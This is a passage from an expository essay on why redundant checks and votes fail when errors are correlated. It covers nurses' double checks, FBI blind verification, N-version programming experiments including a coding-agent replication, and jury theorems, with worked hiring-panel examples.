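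Simulations show in more detail how checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double checks could have corrected 29 errors made in ordering or preparing drugs, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 exercise with planted errors, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check, so a chart can have a second signature even when most of the check was skipped.

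Smaller hospital studies have had mixed results. One Australian hospital let one nurse give medicines that had previously required two. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, staff reported four errors in seven months of single checking and five in the same months of the year before. These numbers are too small to show that the two systems are equally safe, and they exclude unreported errors. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a 2024 study, double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

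Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed thirteen studies, only three of them randomised. They found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. Most of the studies that compared the two hadn't established whether the checks were independent, so a poor result could mean that double checking doesn't work or that the nurses weren't checking independently.

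The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient safety organisation, answered in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended using independent checks judiciously. There is some evidence that checks catch mistakes. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) mentions studies in community pharmacies where the second person caught a mistake in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases. Roughly half of these mistakes were potentially significant. But these counts don't include the mistakes that both people missed, or show how many the first person would have made if there had been no second person to check.

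*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, examines why nurses skip or shorten the checks. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. It warns, as Koyama and colleagues do, that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the second nurse worked independently or paid attention.

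### Taking less care because others will check

A second checker can also change how the first person works. One objection to double-checking is that it spreads responsibility, so each nurse may rely on the other. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, but Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make a site less secure. One reason was "social shirking", in which guards make less effort because they expect others to do the work. Another was that each new guard might be working with the attackers.

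Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's numerical example, in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 60% each then stop 84% of attacks (1 − 0.4²), four stop 76%, and six stop none because nobody is making any effort.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of shirking. Bunn showed that if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the group's effectiveness rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100%. He found no public data showing which curve is right. He also pointed out that a larger force can increase effort, because guards who would run from a fight they expected to lose may stay if there are more of them. Bunn suggested measuring the effect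 in the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage.

Shirking could cancel the benefit of voting for the three hirers. If each is less careful because two others will also vote, and their individual error rates rise from 20% to about 29%, the majority errs 20% of the time, the same as one careful hirer. This can happen even if their errors remain independent. The multiplication fails here because the 20% figure describes people who work alone.

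### Blind checks

When one verdict influences another, the obvious remedy is to keep the first verdict from the second person. This also protects a checker who might otherwise agree with a senior colleague for the sake of reputation. The FBI laboratory introduced such blind checks after the Mayfield case. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the changes. Previously, examiners could choose who verified their matches, and supervisors could replace a verifier who refused to confirm a match and leave the refusal unrecorded. Under the new rules, a supervisor chooses the checker. In a blind check, the checker comes from a different team and receives an unmarked photograph of the print.

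The laboratory uses blind checks mainly when an examiner has reached a conclusion about only one print in a case, because it sees the greatest risk of error in those cases. If the conclusion is a match, it gets both an ordinary verification and a blind one. The laboratory also sends exclusions and inconclusive comparisons for blind checking, because a checker who received only matches could guess the first examiner's verdict. The inspector general had recommended mixing in decoy prints, but the staff found realistic decoys difficult and slow to produce. Most other matches still go to a verifier who knows the first verdict.

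Examiners told the inspector general that they couldn't guess the first conclusion from a blind package. All the examiners interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been extremely rare before 2004. This is encouraging, because a check can only remove errors if the checker sometimes disagrees. But the laboratory had changed its training, record-keeping and ordinary verifications at the same time, and we can't tell from the interviews whether it now makes fewer mistakes.

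In hospitals, the main argument for blind checks is that primed ones have had poor results. A nurse who repeats a calculation from scratch can't just accept a colleague's wrong answer, but the work takes time that a busy ward may not have. This is why ISMP advises using such checks judiciously. A hospital that reserves them for its most dangerous drugs could give each check more attention, much as the FBI concentrates on single prints.

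A blind check doesn't reduce shirking, because the first person still knows that a check will follow. It also doesn't remove any causes of shared error that lie in the case itself. In the example with hard candidates, the three hirers never learn each other's verdicts, yet all three are wrong about the same 4.4% of candidates. An examiner who didn't know the FBI's verdict would still have found the same eight details that persuaded Moses.

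## From 1985: separate programmers who make the same mistakes

Software provides some of the best evidence on whether people who never communicate still make mistakes on the same cases, because researchers can ask many programmers to write a program for the same task separately and then test each program a million times.

Unlike a relay, which wears out, a program fails because somebody made a mistake while writing it, so a backup copy fails on exactly the same inputs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a remedy that he and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had been developing since 1975. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without contact with each other. All the programs then receive the same input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Avizienis found an early form of the idea in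 an 1834 article, which recommended giving a calculation to "separate and independent computers", who were then people, and having them use different methods.

His "fundamental conjecture" was that separate work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two programs. To keep the work separate, he banned direct contact between teams and had a coordinating team answer all their questions in writing. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) remark that early users of the method seemed to expect more. They assumed that if the teams worked independently, the programs would also fail independently.

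### Cases that are hard for everyone

In their NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed why this doesn't follow. They considered all the programmers who might have done the job, and defined θ for each input as the share whose programs would fail on it. For the hirers, θ is the chance that a randomly chosen hirer misjudges a particular candidate, so it measures how hard that candidate is to judge.

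If the firm picks its hirers separately and they don't communicate, their errors on any one candidate are independent. The chance that n hirers all misjudge that candidate is θⁿ. Over all candidates, the joint error rate is therefore

P(all n err) = average of θⁿ

Multiplying the hirers' error rates gives the n-th power of the average θ instead. The average of the powers is always larger, unless every candidate is equally difficult. For two hirers with an average error rate of p, the difference is the variance of θ:

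P(both err) = p² + Var(θ)

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Somebody picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26), not 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to apply.

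The earlier example, in which one candidate in five was hard to judge, works in the same way. Suppose now that the two kinds of candidate differ more. Each hirer is wrong about 5% of the easy candidates and 80% of the hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones have learned to give answers that impress interviewers. Each hirer still errs 20% of the time (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2). But all three err on 10.3% of candidates:

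0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.0001 + 0.1024 = 0.1025

This is about thirteen times the 0.8% that multiplying the error rates gives, and nearly all of it comes from the hard fifth. When one hirer errs, a second also errs 65% of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.56.

Cournot had tried to make jurors' errors independent by sorting trials into categories. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each case is its own category, so the errors are independent within it by definition. This also makes the model hard to apply, because measuring θ for one candidate would take many hirers who had each judged that candidate separately.

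### Why more hirers don't help with the hard fifth

With these hirers, a majority vote of three is wrong about 18.5% of candidates, only slightly less often than one hirer. Voting lowers the error rate on easy candidates but raises it on hard ones.

| Number of hirers | Majority wrong about easy candidates | Majority wrong about hard candidates | Majority wrong overall | Same figure if errors were independent |
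|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 89.6% | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 18.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 98.0% | 19.6% | 2.0% |

Both trends follow from Condorcet's theorem, because each hirer is usually right about an easy candidate and usually wrong about a hard one. A panel of three has the lowest error rate here. A huge panel would be right about every easy candidate and wrong about every hard one, so its error rate would be 20%, the same as a single hirer's.

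Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs. As the number of program versions grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases that more than half of the programmers get wrong, plus half the share of cases that exactly half get wrong. In some of their examples, an intermediate number of versions worked best.

Voting can even raise the error rate when each person's average error rate is well below one half. Suppose each hirer has an independent 60% chance of misjudging each candidate in one third of the pool and never misjudges the rest. Each hirer errs 20% of the time, but a majority of three errs 21.6% of the time, and a huge panel would err on about a third of all candidates. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting can't raise the error rate if no more than half of the judges would get any given case wrong.

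Even then, adding judges may reduce errors less than expected. The report gives a hypothetical example that its authors considered reasonable. All programs handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and at most 10% of programs fail on any other input. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs, but in the example it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

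A firm that hires only on a unanimous yes still gains something from a larger panel. In the example with the hard fifth, all nine hirers err together on 2.7% of candidates, compared with 10.3% for a panel of three. But 2.7% is 1 in 37, whereas multiplying the nine error rates gives about 1 in 2 million.

### Hirers who use different methods

A case that is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each method of working its own set of difficulties. If one hirer uses method A and another uses method B, the formula for two hirers becomes

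P(both err) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the two methods' average error rates. The covariance at the end is positive if the same candidates tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if candidates who are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the hirers err together less often than if their errors were independent.

Suppose one hirer relies on an interview, another on a work sample and the third on references. A different fifth of the candidates is hard to judge by each method, with no overlap. Each hirer still errs on 80% of the candidates who are hard to judge by their method and 5% of the others, which is 20% overall.

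| | Same method for all three | Independent errors | Three methods with separate hard fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two given hirers both err | 13% | 4% | 1.75% |
| All three err | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0.125% |
| Majority errs | 18.5% | 10.4% | 5.0% |

This example is optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and suggested that better-than-independent errors might be only a mathematical curiosity. A smaller benefit is more plausible, because if two methods are equally good but their difficult cases differ at least somewhat, a pair that uses both will err together less often, on average, than a pair that uses only one.

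Negative correlations sometimes occur between particular faults. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes pairs of faults in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. One faulty function could only give a wrong 1 and its counterpart could only give a wrong 0, so they were never wrong at the same time. Similarly, a hirer whose only errors are false hires and one whose only errors are false rejections can't misjudge the same candidate.

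Mixing methods doesn't always improve a majority vote. Suppose that each of three methods always misjudges its own fixed 20% of candidates, and that whenever one method misjudges a candidate, exactly one other does too. The three methods are never all wrong, so their joint error rate is zero, but the majority is wrong about 30% of candidates. Three hirers who shared one of these methods would err on only 20%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix in a vote of three.

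Littlewood and colleagues point out that using the best method twice may produce fewer errors than pairing it with a much less accurate one, even if the two methods tend to fail on different cases. A firm would need to know both how accurate each method is and which candidates it gets wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their figures for how difficulty varies. Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

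The program was for a simple anti-missile system. It took a set of radar readings, worked out whether each of fifteen conditions held, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, depended on whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

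Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input differed. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on less than 1% of the inputs.

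Two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the tests. If failures had been independent, the expected number would be about 127, according to the 2026 Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming*. The difference is 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

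Attending the same university didn't explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times, and the Irvine program failed every time the Virginia program did. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

Voting still reduced failures on average. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives average failure rates of 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for majority votes of three. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have reduced the rate for majority votes to about 1 per million. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

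### How separate programs came to fail together

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are on a line. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

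This fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some cases are hard for most people. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found apparently different errors that caused failures on the same inputs. Some unusual inputs were difficult to handle at several points in the program, so programs with errors in different places still failed on the same tests.

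Bishop describes another way for unrelated errors to coincide. If a program answers yes when any one of several conditions holds, a mistake about one condition has no effect while another holds. Mistakes in two programs then become visible on the same inputs. Similarly, suppose that half of all job candidates lack a required licence, and every hirer correctly rejects them. A hirer who errs on 20% of all candidates then errs on 40% of licensed candidates. If two such hirers err independently on licensed candidates, they both err on 8% of all candidates, which is twice the product of their error rates. Bishop thought the anti-missile program might be close to a worst case for this effect, because its specification combines so many conditions in this way.

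An unclear specification can also mislead every programmer who works from it, as a vague job description can mislead every interviewer. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment and thought it caused none of the shared faults. In other experiments, the specification was a major cause. Bishop cites a German study of reactor software in which 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing came from the specification.

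Training can make every member of a group more accurate while making their errors more closely related. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine this trade-off for programs that developers test and correct, for example by comparing the programs' outputs. Such comparisons reveal a fault only if the programs disagree. Suppose that training eliminates the hirers' errors on easy candidates but leaves their errors on the hard fifth unchanged. Each hirer's error rate falls from 20% to 16%, but the majority's falls only from 18.5% to 17.9%. When one hirer errs, the chance that another errs on the same candidate rises from 65% to 80%.

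### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson hadn't tested N-version programming properly. They objected that the experiment used a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", had too few acceptance tests, set a task too small to allow much diversity, and didn't enforce strict rules on communication. An experiment at UCLA with six flight-control programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

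Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA researchers hadn't published failure rates or tested for independence. UCLA's programmers were students too, and their 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short one. As for communication, some of the programmers in the 1986 experiment were 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other. A program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with none.

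The strongest part of the reply was a replication by NASA, which used twenty programs and a development process close to UCLA's. The NASA researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Bishop reports that voting among groups of three programs reduced the average failure rate in that experiment by a factor of only about four.

The critics were still partly right about methods. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and much more testing, in which the programs shared fewer faults and an average group of three failed about thirteen times less often than a single program. Careful work can reduce shared errors, but no experiment had shown that it makes the remaining errors independent. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than some of their critics suggested. They wrote that their result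 might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be useful. They objected to calculating the safety of critical systems as if failures were independent.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing 27 programs by hand takes a lot of work, which limited replications for decades. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test software. They gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then tested those 48 on a million random inputs.

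Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if their failures were independent (z = 29.2). Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie nearly in a line, this circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so a program could wrongly report that the points don't fit.

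Using different agents did little to prevent this. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. Programs in different languages also shared the circle mistake. Ron and colleagues list the specification and the overlapping text and code used to train the agents' models as possible shared causes.

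The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced the average more than a thousandfold, to about 0.3.

Even the threefold gain came largely from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures by single programs. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each. None of the eleven accepted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so a user who had known which agent to trust would have done better without a vote.

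About two thirds of the groups of three never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which suggests that voting removed most of the failures peculiar to one program and left a single set of shared ones. The figures would fit a mistake that about 18 of the 48 programs have in common. In that case, 31% of groups of three would include at least two programs that make the mistake. Larger groups would have a majority that makes it less often, because fewer than half of the programs do, but about 19% of groups of nine still would.

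## From 1985: what an extra opinion adds when errors are correlated

Forecasters often give numbers, such as next year's sales, so someone who consults several can average their forecasts instead of taking a vote. In the 1980s, decision researchers worked out how much another forecaster improves that average when the forecasters' errors are correlated. Their formula is a quick way to estimate how much correlation reduces the benefit of consulting many forecasters, although it doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no votes.

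### The effective number of judges

Suppose that n hirers each estimate how many sales a candidate would make in a year. Their estimates are right on average, each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

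The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the **effective number**, the number of independent judgements whose average would be as precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average estimate of three hirers whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 is only as accurate as that of 3/1.6, or about 1.9, independent hirers. If each hirer's error has a standard deviation of 10 sales, averaging three independent estimates reduces it to 5.8, but averaging these three reduces it only to 7.3.

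As n grows, the effective number of independent hirers approaches 1/ρ, because averaging cancels out the errors peculiar to each hirer but not the error they all share. At ρ = 0.3, an unlimited number of hirers would be worth about 3.3 independent ones.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
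| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), where they called such upper bounds "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein described the contribution of one more correlated expert as "usually very little". The simple version of the formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995), Jacobs found that the effective number has an exact value in some cases but only upper and lower bounds in others.

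The low ceiling makes the choice of the next judge important. Robin Hogarth had shown in 1978 that an extra expert is worth more if they lower the group's average correlation. Suppose two hirers' scores each correlate 0.5 with candidates' later performance and 0.6 with each other. If a third hirer just like them is added, the average of the three scores correlates 0.58 with performance. Adding a less accurate third hirer instead, whose scores correlate 0.4 with performance but only 0.2 with each of the other hirers' scores, raises that figure to 0.63.

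Experts' forecasts are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.6. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and above 0.8 in economics and sports. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these are correlations between forecasts, and the effective number depends on correlations between errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are nearly right, so a high correlation between their forecasts doesn't prove that their errors are correlated.

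Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available pieces of information and adds some random error. The correlation between those pieces of information was a major factor in how much the experts agreed. If one hirer looks only at a test and another only at references, and neither makes random errors, their opinions are exactly as correlated as the test and the references are. Giving hirers different information therefore makes their opinions less alike only to the extent that the pieces of information are not correlated with each other.

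### From averages to votes

The effective number measures the precision of an average, so it can't replace the number of hirers in the majority formula. Two independent hirers who toss a coin when they disagree are wrong 20% of the time, the same as one hirer. A majority vote of three hirers at ρ = 0.3 is usually wrong less often than one hirer, but it wouldn't be if the three voted like 1.9 independent hirers.

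The error rate of a vote depends on how θ, the share of hirers who would misjudge a candidate, varies from one candidate to the next. Analysts often assume that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, because the average error rate and ρ then determine the whole distribution. With an average of 0.2, the first two factors in the chain rule are 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.8ρ, as before. The third, the chance that the last hirer errs when both others have, is (0.2 + 1.8ρ) / (1 + ρ).

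At ρ = 0.3 the factors are 0.2, 0.44 and 0.57, so all three hirers err on 5.0% of candidates. Any two given hirers both err on 8.8%. Adding up the three pairs counts each triple error three times, so the majority's error rate is 3 × 8.8% − 2 × 5.0%, or 16.4%.

| Error correlation ρ | All three err | Majority of three errs | Unanimous verdict is wrong | Majority of a huge panel errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
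| 0 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 1 in 65 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 12.9% | 1 in 29 | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 16.4% | 1 in 13 | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 18.4% | 1 in 9 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 in 5 | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the joint error rate. The majority's error rate rises more slowly, but at a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote among three hirers avoids less than a fifth of the errors a single hirer would make, compared with almost half if their errors are independent. At that correlation, a very large panel is wrong more often than three hirers whose errors are independent.

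Correlated errors also make unanimity less convincing. At ρ = 0.3, all three hirers are right for 61.4% of candidates and all three are wrong for 5.0%, so 1 in 13 of their unanimous verdicts, counting both hires and rejections, is wrong. As with independent hirers, the share of unanimous hires who are unsuitable also depends on how many candidates are suitable.

*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) estimates a large group's error rate by treating the group as 1/ρ independent voters and using a normal approximation. At ρ = 0.3 this gives a very large panel an error rate of about 8.5%, well below the 12.1% in the table. The paper calls this step an abuse of the central limit theorem, because the theorem's usual conditions don't hold when all voters are equally correlated.

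### Why the pairwise correlation doesn't settle the matter

The figures in the table depend on the beta distribution as well as on ρ. Two pools of candidates illustrate how much the distribution matters. In both, each hirer errs 20% of the time and any two hirers' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

| | Many doubtful candidates | A few deceptive candidates |
|---|---|---|
| How the hirers err | 44% of the time on 45% of candidates, never on the rest | Always on 7% of candidates, 14% of the time on the rest |
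| All three err | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Majority of three errs | 18.7% | 11.9% |
| Majority of a huge panel errs | 0% | 7.0% |

The pool in which all three hirers err together more often has fewer wrong majorities. Both pools have the same number of overlaps between pairs of hirers, and a candidate whom all three misjudge accounts for three of these overlaps but only one wrong majority. In the first pool, the majority of a very large panel is never wrong, because fewer than half of the hirers misjudge any given candidate. In the second, every hirer misjudges the deceptive 7% of candidates, so the majority is wrong about them whatever the panel's size.

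The economist Serguei Kaniovski studied how a group's accuracy depends on these patterns. His formula calculates the full distribution of votes from individual error rates, pairwise correlations and higher-order correlations. For three hirers, the higher-order term describes how often all three err together, beyond what the pairwise correlations imply. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites his work for the point that groups with different correlations can have the same chance of a correct decision.

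The same paper derives a minimum for the majority's accuracy from pairwise correlations alone, but the true figure can be much higher. In its most extreme example, just over half of the members, chosen at random for each case, are right and the rest are wrong. With three members, two are right on each case, so each member is wrong a third of the time but the majority is never wrong. The correlation between any two members' errors is −0.5.

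A firm that wants to know its panel's error rate therefore has to count how often two and three hirers err on the same candidate.

### Jury theorems for correlated votes

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough majority is almost never wrong. From the 1980s, mathematicians and political scientists looked for versions of the theorem that allow correlated votes. Krishna Ladha proved several between 1992 and 1995. He showed that the majority's error rate still falls to zero as the group grows if the average covariance between votes is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extended this to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

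The average covariance between voters' errors can shrink as a group grows if each voter shares sources with only a few others. Suppose a million voters are divided into groups of ten friends who share news, and the groups are independent of one another. Each voter's errors are then correlated with those of only nine others, and adding voters from new groups brings in new evidence. But on a hiring panel, every new member reads the same CV, so the average covariance stays the same however large the panel becomes.

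A shrinking covariance is enough to make large groups reliable, but it isn't necessary. In their survey, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a group whose members each have some chance of following an opinion leader. Suppose the leader and the members are each right 80% of the time when they judge for themselves. If each member's chance of following the leader is below 37.5%, the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right, because more than half of the members vote correctly even when the leader is wrong. Yet the error correlation doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the chance of following is 30%, the correlation is 0.09 in a group of any size. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, constructed a large family of other cases in which the average covariance stays positive and the theorem still holds.

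Ladha's 1993 theorem covers interchangeable members, meaning that any three are as likely to be the ones in error as any other three. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had shown that such votes fit the difficulty model that Eckhardt and Lee applied to programs, in which errors are independent once θ is fixed. Ladha gave conditions under which the majority is more reliable than a single member. A beta distribution meets these conditions if its average error rate is below one half.

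The beta distribution can also describe voters who influence each other. Ladha and the statistician Sven Berg used an urn to model opinions that spread by contagion. For example, an urn might start with one black ball and four white ones. Each hirer draws a ball, errs if it is black, and returns it with five more of the same colour. The first hirer errs 20% of the time. If the first errs, the second errs 60% of the time (6 of 10 balls are black), and if both err, the third errs 73% of the time (11 of 15). All three therefore err together 8.8% of the time, the same as in the row for ρ = 0.5, so we can't tell from a record of votes whether hirers influenced each other or merely faced the same difficulties.

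### Jurors who share the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that even these theorems usually treated each vote as a separate signal of the truth. The law forbids jurors to use evidence from outside the courtroom, so their votes are signals of what the shared evidence shows.

In their model, an ideal observer would draw the best possible conclusion from the evidence, and each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the same conclusion. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to agree with the ideal observer. It doesn't help when the evidence would mislead even the ideal observer, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, its error rate therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is misleading.

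Suppose that 10% of candidates' files are misleading and that each hirer reads a file as an ideal observer would 87.5% of the time. Each hirer is still wrong about 20% of candidates (0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2). A majority of three is wrong 13.4% of the time, and no larger panel can get below 10%.

In this model, with equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable candidates, about 10.2% of the three hirers' unanimous verdicts are wrong, and a unanimous panel of any size would be wrong at least 10% of the time. If nine candidates in ten are unsuitable, even a huge panel's unanimous acceptances are wrong about half the time. Dietrich and List point out that a court requiring 95% certainty of guilt might never be able to convict based on the votes, even if ten million jurors all agreed. In a large jury, unanimity isn't stronger evidence than the ordinary level of agreement, because once the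 votes have made clear what the file suggests, the remaining votes add almost nothing.

The argument depends on the jurors having no useful evidence of their own. An interviewer who notices something that isn't in the file adds new evidence. Dietrich and List's limit then applies to all the panel's evidence, and a firm can lower the limit by collecting better evidence, such as a work sample.

### Conditioning on the problem

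Group members can also err together for reasons other than shared evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks economists in 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists may still err together because they read the same data, rely on the same theory or all have a headache from the weather. Their votes can be independent only if one holds fixed everything that affects more than one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann call all these circumstances, together with the right answer, the "problem".

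Condorcet assumed that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, but no way of defining the cases makes both assumptions plausible at once. For a single problem, independence is plausible, but it isn't safe to assume that most voters will be right. Economists may be right more than half the time across all problems, for example, but few of them predicted that the banking crisis would cause a major recession. Averaged over many problems, it is plausible that voters are right more than half the time, but not that their errors are independent.

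Dietrich and Spiekermann replaced his second assumption with a weaker one. Problems on which each voter has a 70% chance of being right, for example, must be at least as common as problems on which each has a 30% chance, and the same must hold for any other two chances equally far above and below 50%. A majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, but its error rate approaches the limit that Eckhardt and Lee found for programs. That limit is above zero if there are problems that most voters would get wrong.

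One of their illustrations shows how slowly a group improves when voters have close to an even chance of being right on most problems. A voter's chance of being right varies by problem from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and 60% is the most common. A single voter is wrong 43% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 41% of the time, and a majority vote of an unlimited number is wrong 35% of the time.

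If the condition fails, larger groups can do worse. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are difficult, with each voter right 49% of the time. A single voter is wrong on about 26% of all problems, but a majority vote of a very large group is wrong on about half, because it gets the difficult ones wrong. The hiring panels facing the hard fifth of candidates also broke the condition, because there were no candidates on whom they were right exactly 80% of the time to balance those on whom they were right only 20% of the time.

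In Condorcet's theory, discussion among voters threatens their independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem treats discussion as part of the problem voters face, so it helps if it makes them more likely to be right and harms if it misleads them. Critics object that nobody knows exactly which causes voters share or how many problems are easy. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that their conclusion requires only a judgement about which kinds of problem are more common. That judgement is enough to show that larger groups do better, but a firm can't work out its panel's error rate without knowing how common each kind is.

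### The error floor

To put a number on the limit, one has to assume how the shared causes vary. A standard choice is a single factor with a normal distribution. Suppose that on each candidate every hirer has a hidden score, and errs if it is too low:

score = √r × U + √(1 − r) × V

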